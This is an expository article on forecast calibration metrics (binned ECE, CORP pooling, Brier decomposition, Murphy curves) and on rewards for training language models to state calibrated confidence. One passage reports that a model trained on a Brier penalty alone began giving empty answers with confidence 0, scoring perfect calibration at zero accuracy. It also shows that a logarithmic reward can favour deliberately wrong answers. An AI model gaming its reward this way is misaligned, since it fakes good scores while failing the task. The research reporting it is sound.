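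A second objection is statistical bias. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin differs from the stated probability by chance, and taking the absolute value counts every such difference as an error. If a bin holds ten cases, each with a true and stated probability of 0.7, the average gap between 0.7 and the observed share is about 0.11. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.01. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that this noise never disappears if the bins narrow so fast that the number of cases in each stays bounded as the data grow. Wide bins instead understate miscalibration, because real errors in opposite directions cancel inside them.

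Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten real image classifiers and generated artificial data from these curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The ordinary ECE was most biased when the model was perfectly calibrated. The bias matters because researchers use the ECE to choose between methods of correcting a network's confidence. Choosing among three correction methods by the ordinary ECE gave the best one for only three of the ten classifiers, compared with seven for a less biased estimator. In a further simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

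The third objection, which would remain even with unlimited data, is that the ECE doesn't measure whether forecasts are informative. A model whose confidence is always 0.7, like model B in the previous section, can have an ECE of zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, quantify the loss from such a constant forecast. When the true chances are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the earlier rain example, a constant 0.5 scores 0.16 worse than the best forecast. They attribute all of this loss to lost information, not miscalibration. Recalibration can't recover it, because it can only replace one constant with another.

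### Pooling in place of bins

CORP, the method of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, lets the data determine the bins. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based, where PAV is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s. CORP assumes that events with a higher stated probability really are at least as likely as those with a lower one. It works as follows:

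1. Sort the cases by stated probability. Cases with exactly the same probability form one group.
2. Compare the frequency of the event in neighbouring groups. Wherever it decreases as the stated probability rises, merge the two groups and use their joint frequency. Repeat until no decrease is left.
3. Plot each case's pooled frequency against its stated probability, and join the points with straight lines.
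4. Add a consistency band, which shows how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were calibrated.

In the example, the first answer is right and the second is wrong, so they merge at a frequency of 0.5. The third and fourth follow the same pattern and also merge at 0.5. The fifth and sixth are right but the seventh is wrong, so all three merge into one group.

| Confidences | Right answers | Pooled frequency |
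|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| 0.99 | 1 of 1 | 1 |

The curve is flat across each group, and the flat stretches can be read as automatically chosen bins. For the European centre's uncorrected ensemble at Niamey, pooling grouped all forecasts between 17% and 38%, and it rained after 12.5% of them. Another group contained the forecasts between 40% and 81%, and it rained after 48% of those.

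To build the consistency band, a computer generates new outcomes many times as if the stated probabilities were true, and repeats the pooling each time. The band contains the middle 90% of the resulting curves at each point. For large datasets, the CORP software uses a formula instead to save time. Where the real curve leaves the band, chance is not a good explanation for the miscalibration. A confidence band, by contrast, surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true one may lie.

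Dimitriadis and colleagues show that CORP converges to the true curve as data accumulate, provided the curve never decreases. A diagram with a fixed number of bins generally doesn't, because each bin averages over different probabilities however many cases it contains. In their simulations, CORP was also more accurate in small samples than every binned alternative they tried, except when the true curve was nearly flat, where a very small number of bins did slightly better.

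### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The pooled frequencies also make it possible to divide a score into parts. Take any proper scoring rule and compute three averages on the same cases: S for the forecasts as issued, S_C for the pooled frequencies used as forecasts, and S_R for a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of the event. Then

MCB = S − S_C,
DSC = S_R − S_C,
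UNC = S_R,

and S = MCB − DSC + UNC. Miscalibration (MCB) is what the forecaster would have saved by stating the pooled frequencies. Discrimination (DSC) is how much better these are than the best constant forecast. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the outcomes and measures how hard the task was.

The split is exact because S_C and S_R each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave S. Pooling is known to give the lowest average penalty on the data among all relabellings of the forecasts that keep their order (ties allowed), whichever proper score is used. Leaving the forecasts unchanged is one such relabelling, so S_C is at most S and MCB cannot be negative. Giving every case the overall frequency is another, so S_C is at most S_R and DSC cannot be negative.

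Earlier ways of splitting the Brier score lacked some of these guarantees. Murphy's 1973 split is exact only if the forecasts take a limited number of values. Philip Dawid's 1986 version replaces each forecast with the frequency observed after exactly that forecast. With eight different confidences, it would replace each one with its own outcome, giving a perfect score and attributing the whole original Brier score to miscalibration.

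For the eight answers, the Brier score is 0.284. The pooled frequencies score 0.208 and a constant 0.625 scores 0.234, so

0.284 = 0.076 − 0.026 + 0.234.

The model scores worse than one that always assigns a confidence of 0.625, because its miscalibration term is larger than its discrimination term. But these eight cases only illustrate the arithmetic and are too few to judge any model. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with these confidences would get five or fewer answers right about 22% of the time.

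At Niamey, the raw ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast, with an MCB of 0.066 and a DSC of 0.044. Statistical correction lowered the score to 0.232. It reduced the MCB to 0.018 but also reduced the DSC to 0.030, so the corrected probabilities were better calibrated but slightly less informative. A purely statistical model produced the best forecasts, with a score of 0.206 and a DSC of 0.056.

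### Solar flares

Calibration and discrimination can rank forecasters in opposite orders. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares on 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Flares of the forecast class occurred on 30.3% of the days, so UNC is 0.211 for every forecaster. The last column, UNC minus DSC, is the score after ideal recalibration.

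| Forecaster | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Score if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

ASSA is well calibrated, and its curve lies mostly inside the consistency band. MCSTAT announced flares with too much confidence. On calibration alone, or on the Brier score, ASSA wins. But MCSTAT was better at telling days with flares from days without, and a user who can recalibrate the forecasts should prefer it. ASSA's weakness has no such remedy, since relabelling its probabilities would not improve how it sorts the days. (The scores in the last column are somewhat too good, because the recalibration uses the same days that it is tested on.)

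Dimitriadis and colleagues propose the MCB of the Brier score as the standard calibration metric. It needs no bins or other settings, and it comes from decomposing a proper score, so a reader also sees discrimination. If the observed frequencies already rise with the stated probabilities, MCB equals the traditional measure, the average squared gap between the frequencies and the probabilities. They prefer the Brier score to the logarithmic score here because it is always finite. ASSA's logarithmic score and logarithmic MCB are both infinite, although by the Brier score it is among the best calibrated of the four. One practical drawback is that MCB is in squared units, so its values are not comparable with those of ECE. Probabilities that are all wrong by 0.1 give an ECE of 0.1 but an MCB of only 0.01.

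### Other repairs

Some researchers keep the bins but reduce the errors that binning causes. One method estimates how much of the gap in each bin is due to chance and subtracts it. Another, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, puts the same number of cases in every bin and adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Like CORP, it assumes that the true curve does not decrease. On data resembling real classifiers, its bias was about a third smaller than that of the subtraction method, but subtraction did better for perfectly calibrated models. Using equal numbers of cases per bin helped in every comparison. Image classifiers are so confident that equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. These methods all still produce an ECE, which readers know how to interpret.

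Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with kernel smoothing. At each point between 0 and 1, they average the differences between outcome and confidence, with more weight on nearby cases, and then add up the absolute values of these averages. Their procedure sets the width of the smoothing automatically. Their main concern is that a tiny change in the forecasts can make the ECE jump. If an event happens half of the time and a forecaster always says 0.5, the calibration error is 0. If the forecasts change to 0.501 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.499 whenever it isn't, no user would notice, but the error without bins rises to 0.499. Smoothing avoids the jump because it averages over both groups. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that their metric stays close to the distance between the forecaster and the nearest perfectly calibrated one. They object that isotonic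 regression (the fit that pooling produces), subtraction and cumulative methods offer no such guarantee.

The objection applies to MCB, which jumps from 0 to 0.249 in this example. But DSC also jumps, from 0 to 0.25, so the Brier score hardly changes. Together, these values describe the new forecasts reasonably well, since the forecasts separate the events perfectly and only need relabelling. The jump in MCB is misleading only if someone reports MCB alone.

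Smoothing also requires choosing a width. In their study of calibration over meanings, Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 so that their results would be comparable with earlier work that used bins of that width. They accepted a slightly weaker guarantee as a result. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the accompanying plots for leaving out sharpness, which made it hard to compare two recalibration methods that differed mainly in sharpness.

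A further alternative avoids both bins and smoothing. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the cases by stated probability and plot the running total

Cₖ = (1/n) Σ (outcome − stated probability), summed over the first k cases.

For calibrated forecasts, the line stays close to zero. Where it slopes downwards, the forecasts are too high, and the steepness shows by how much. The metric is the distance between the line's highest and lowest points, including the starting value of zero. It needs no settings, and its behaviour under perfect calibration follows from the theory of random walks, so it also works as a significance test. For the eight answers, the distance is 0.225, while the theory gives an average of about 0.21 for a calibrated forecaster, though this figure is rough with so few cases. The result agrees with the earlier conclusion that the data show nothing. Dimitriadis and colleagues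 grant that cumulative methods have appealing mathematical properties but find them unintuitive, and most people do find a slope harder to read than a distance from the diagonal.

The problems with binned ECE may matter less than the critics suggest, at least for image classifiers. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram et al. (2024) compared the binned ECE of pre-trained networks with a smoothed, continuous version, and the two stayed close in these initial experiments. There is more reason for caution when test sets are small or when the models being compared have nearly equal errors.

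### Where CORP can mislead

CORP assumes that frequency rises with stated probability, which is usually reasonable, but the method hides some errors when the assumption fails. Model C in the previous section was right 90% of the time when it said 0.5 and 50% of the time when it said 0.9. Pooling merges the two groups at 70%, which gives an MCB of 0.12 and a DSC of 0, although the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency is 0.16. The flat curve correctly shows that higher confidence is no sign of a better answer, but not that the more confident answers were right less often.

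In small samples, the fit can also look better than it is, because CORP tests the pooled frequencies on the same outcomes used to compute them. In the example, the pooled frequency of 1 rests on a single answer. As a result, even a calibrated forecaster will nearly always have an MCB above zero, and uninformative forecasts will often have a DSC above zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration on separate data. This removes the bias, but MCB and DSC are then no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative.

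Finally, the bands assume that the cases are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. Rain on one day makes rain on the next more likely, and several questions about the same document may be hard for the same reason. With such data, the bands can be too narrow.

### Judging whether a question is answerable

*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the split to language models. The researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. To find out what kind of negative example the classifier needs, they trained some classifiers on unanswerable questions with their original passages and others on questions made unanswerable simply by deleting the passage. They then calibrated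 both kinds on the same labelled examples, with the passages included, and tested them on 1,312 new SQuAD 2.0 questions, half of them answerable.

| Model and training | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, passages kept | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.167 |
| Qwen, passages deleted | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| Gemma, passages kept | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.156 |
| Gemma, passages deleted | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.136 |

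UNC is 0.250 throughout. Within each model, the two classifiers are almost equally well calibrated, and most of the difference in Brier score comes from discrimination, so comparing calibration error alone would have missed most of the effect. This fits the theory, because calibrating on the same examples could correct a classifier's probabilities but not add a distinction it had failed to learn.

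Zhang and colleagues warn that the pooled fit "can be optimistic on finite evaluation samples", and use the split only to describe the difference. Their main evidence is the Brier score on new questions, with uncertainty intervals that treat all questions about the same article as one unit. The advantage of keeping the passages disappeared or reversed for some other ways of fitting the classifier and for some other layers of the models. On a second dataset, RepLiQA, discrimination again accounted for most of the difference, but a classifier given only the number of words in the question and passage also did well. Good scores on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has related the question to the text.

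## Scoring and training the confidence that language models state

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in its answer by asking the model for the probability that the answer is right, which is its stated confidence, or by computing the probability that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Studies disagree about which is better calibrated, partly because the probability of the tokens depends on the preceding text.

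Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They gave short questions from four datasets to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token probability, which they averaged over the tokens so that length doesn't count. The mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. With the bare question, it was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset; with the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20.

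The change of text also affected how well the token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers better than token probability did before the change and worse than it did after. The change also shifted the difference in ECE between the two kinds of confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average size of that difference (0.304). Switching to another estimator of ECE shifted the difference by at most 0.027, so for this comparison the prompt matters far more than the choice of bins.

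When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right, the probability models stated was just 0.056 higher for a right answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs, they gave both answers the same probability. On one dataset, writing a right answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised the stated confidence by 0.114. The models did not reason before answering, so these results may not carry over to models that do.

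The event that the probability refers to must also be clear. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that a particular answer is right from how often the model solves the question over repeated attempts. If a model solves a question in 60% of attempts, 0.6 is the correct figure for its success rate, but examining a particular answer may justify a higher or lower probability that this answer is right. Most training methods target the probability that a particular answer is right.

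### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes many responses, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess gets no less than admitting ignorance.

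Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a proper scoring rule to this reward, and cite Gneiting and Raftery for the theory. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a stated confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

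p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best report is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model reports 0.7 and 0.40 if it reports 1.

Training on the Brier penalty alone would not work. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained an already accurate model on this penalty alone, it began giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, although its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

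The logarithmic score causes a similar problem even when the reward for correctness is kept. At the honest report, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This expected reward is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right, and positive only when the chance p of being right is above about 0.65. Below that, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating confidence 0. A larger reward for right answers narrows the range of p where this happens, but no finite reward eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score S is safe if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the extra penalty for being right at confidence p, never exceeds the reward for a right answer. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a reward of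 1 is enough to make it safe.

They also tested the prediction in a toy task, where a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On real questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not fall back on invalid answers this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

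In the main experiment, the researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs removed, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
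| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model trained to judge the answers | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1. A model that always said 1 and was right 63% of the time would have a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37. The new reward removed most of this overconfidence but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. It improved discrimination less. Always stating a confidence of 0.621 would have given a Brier score of 0.235 on HotpotQA, not much worse than the 0.21 of the model trained with the new reward.

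On the other datasets, the newly trained model's ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but still large. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the newly trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Why the stated numbers barely move

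Papers from September and October 2026 report that the method works less well on newer reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three such models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. In a simplified model of the training, the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If it writes "0.2" once in a thousand responses, that value gets at most a thousandth of the full push, however well it would score.

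When they trained Qwen3-8B with the Damani reward, its stated confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. From an easier to a harder mathematics test, accuracy fell by 39.1% but mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. They also report that AUROC did not improve during training, but in their test results, average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after.

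To remedy this, they fine-tune the model on examples before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses and assign each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the grade of that response. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, which average 0.6 across all its responses. They pick equal numbers of examples for every target value so the model learns to use the whole scale. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but not to imitate their reasoning. With this preparation, the ECE after training with the Damani reward fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, and accuracy rose slightly. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved.

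*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more complete failure. Over 437 steps of training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward, mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Fine-tuning alone, from the same starting point, reached an ECE of 0.031. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the reward itself. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes such failures to the use of a written number. In the standard algorithm, all tokens of a response share one training signal, so the few that express the confidence get no separate feedback. The paper proposes a differentiable readout of confidence, which training can adjust directly.

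Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, object that the Damani reward leaves models overconfident on unfamiliar tasks and somewhat reduces accuracy. On mathematics, their Qwen2.5-7B model got 56.9% right after ordinary training and 54.8% after training with the Damani reward. They have the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning, and further reduce the reward by a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right and of r² if it is wrong. This raised accuracy to 56.5% and lowered the ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 to 0.16.

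The extra penalty has a side effect, however. If both multiples equal λ, the expected reward is highest when the model states

q = p/(1 + λp(1 − p)),

which is less than p. With λ = 1 and an even chance of being right, the best report is 0.4. The combined reward is therefore no longer proper, and it favours understatement. That can help an overconfident model, but a model that was already calibrated would have a reason to become underconfident.

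### One threshold at a time

Many users don't need a precise probability. They need to know whether an answer is reliable enough to act on, and the required level depends on what a mistake would cost. An elementary scoring rule evaluates a forecast for one such threshold θ. In the version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use in their paper on the triptych, the penalty for a forecast q is

- 2θ if q is above θ and the event does not happen,
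- 2(1 − θ) if q is below θ and the event happens,
- 0 if q is on the correct side of θ,

with a fixed penalty of 2θ(1 − θ) when q equals θ. A threshold of 0.9 suits a user for whom acting on a wrong answer is nine times as costly as ignoring a right one. Each elementary rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it registers only the side of the threshold on which the forecast falls.

Apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these elementary rules. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so it penalizes extreme errors heavily. A Murphy curve plots a forecaster's average elementary score against θ. Its height at ½ is the misclassification rate, and the area under it is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, that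 forecaster is at least as good under every proper score. Among the solar flare forecasts, NOAA's curve was below ASSA's everywhere, whereas the Brier and logarithmic scores ranked ASSA and MCSTAT differently.

The hypothetical models A and B from earlier are both right on 90% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other. A states 0.9 and 0.5 accordingly, and B always states 0.7. Their Murphy curves are identical for thresholds below 0.5, where a user would accept all answers from either model, and above 0.9, where a user would accept none. Between those values A's curve is lower, so A's better information is valuable only to users with thresholds in that range. At a threshold of 0.8, for example, A scores 0.18 and B 0.28. The area between the curves is 0.04, which is the difference between the models' Brier scores.

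Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose to build such a threshold t into ordinary tests. The instructions would announce that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. That is a loss of 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The expected result of answering is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Most current tests correspond to t = 0, where guessing never hurts.

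The points on such a test are an elementary score in another form. Suppose a model answers when its confidence is above t and otherwise says "I don't know". Let y be 1 if the answer it has in mind is right and 0 if not, and let Sₜ be the elementary score of its confidence at the threshold t. It follows from the two definitions that

points = y − Sₜ/(2(1 − t)).

A wrong answer has y = 0 and Sₜ = 2t, which gives −t/(1 − t) points. A right answer that the model withholds has y = 1 and Sₜ = 2(1 − t), which gives 0. For models with the same underlying answers, a test with one announced target therefore compares their Murphy curves at a single point. Because the elementary scores integrate to the Brier score over all thresholds, multiplying the points by 2(1 − t) and integrating over all targets from 0 to 1 gives the Damani reward, which is correctness minus the Brier penalty.

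He, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* why an earlier attempt to train one model for all targets failed. The usual algorithm samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If half of the group answers wrongly and half abstains, each wrong answer gets a score of −1 and each abstention +1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The target affects training only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

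He and colleagues drop the division and gradually scale down the rewards at high targets during training, because the penalties there would otherwise dominate. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the target, but at 0.9 it is less accurate than the user asked for.

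### What developers and benchmarks report

Reports on new models rarely include calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked recent reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration, not a full survey, and it does not cover the models released in autumn 2026. They think the obstacle is convention, because a calibration measure needs only a confidence and a grade for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. Long free-form answers are harder, because it is often unclear what counts as correct.

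Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, is one benchmark that does collect a confidence with each answer. It reports a binned calibration error next to accuracy. That error has the weaknesses of binning, and it does not show whether models state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. Kim and Kang recommend publishing a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, along with the full prompt and the grading rule.

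Some published figures can be mistaken for calibration measures. The "hallucination rate" that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in autumn 2026 is the share of questions on which a model guessed, among those it could not answer correctly. Model A, which answers every question and is perfectly calibrated, would have a rate of 100%. A model that declined whenever it did not know would have a rate of 0%, even if it stated a confidence of 0.6 for answers that were always right.

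### Calibration and honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but it compares only the stated probability with the outcome. A model could represent internally which of its answers are doubtful, yet state 0.7 every time, as model B does, and be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be higher than necessary, but the score alone would not show that the model had better information. A model that faithfully reports a mistaken internal estimate gets a bad score even though its report is honest.

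There is evidence that models represent more about their confidence than they state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline. Stated confidence and token probability each helped predict when a model would decline, and each added information the other lacked, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a pattern of internal activations associated with high confidence made the model decline less often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The activations just before the answer also held information about confidence that neither stated confidence nor token probability fully captured.

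The models may be unable to turn all of that information into a number, so this does not mean that they were hiding anything. Training with a scoring rule may improve their ability to do so, but it could also teach a model to usually state 0.8 for questions of a certain kind. If using the information and following such a habit led to the same answers and numbers, they would earn the same reward, so telling them apart takes experiments on the model's internal activations as well as a record of its forecasts.
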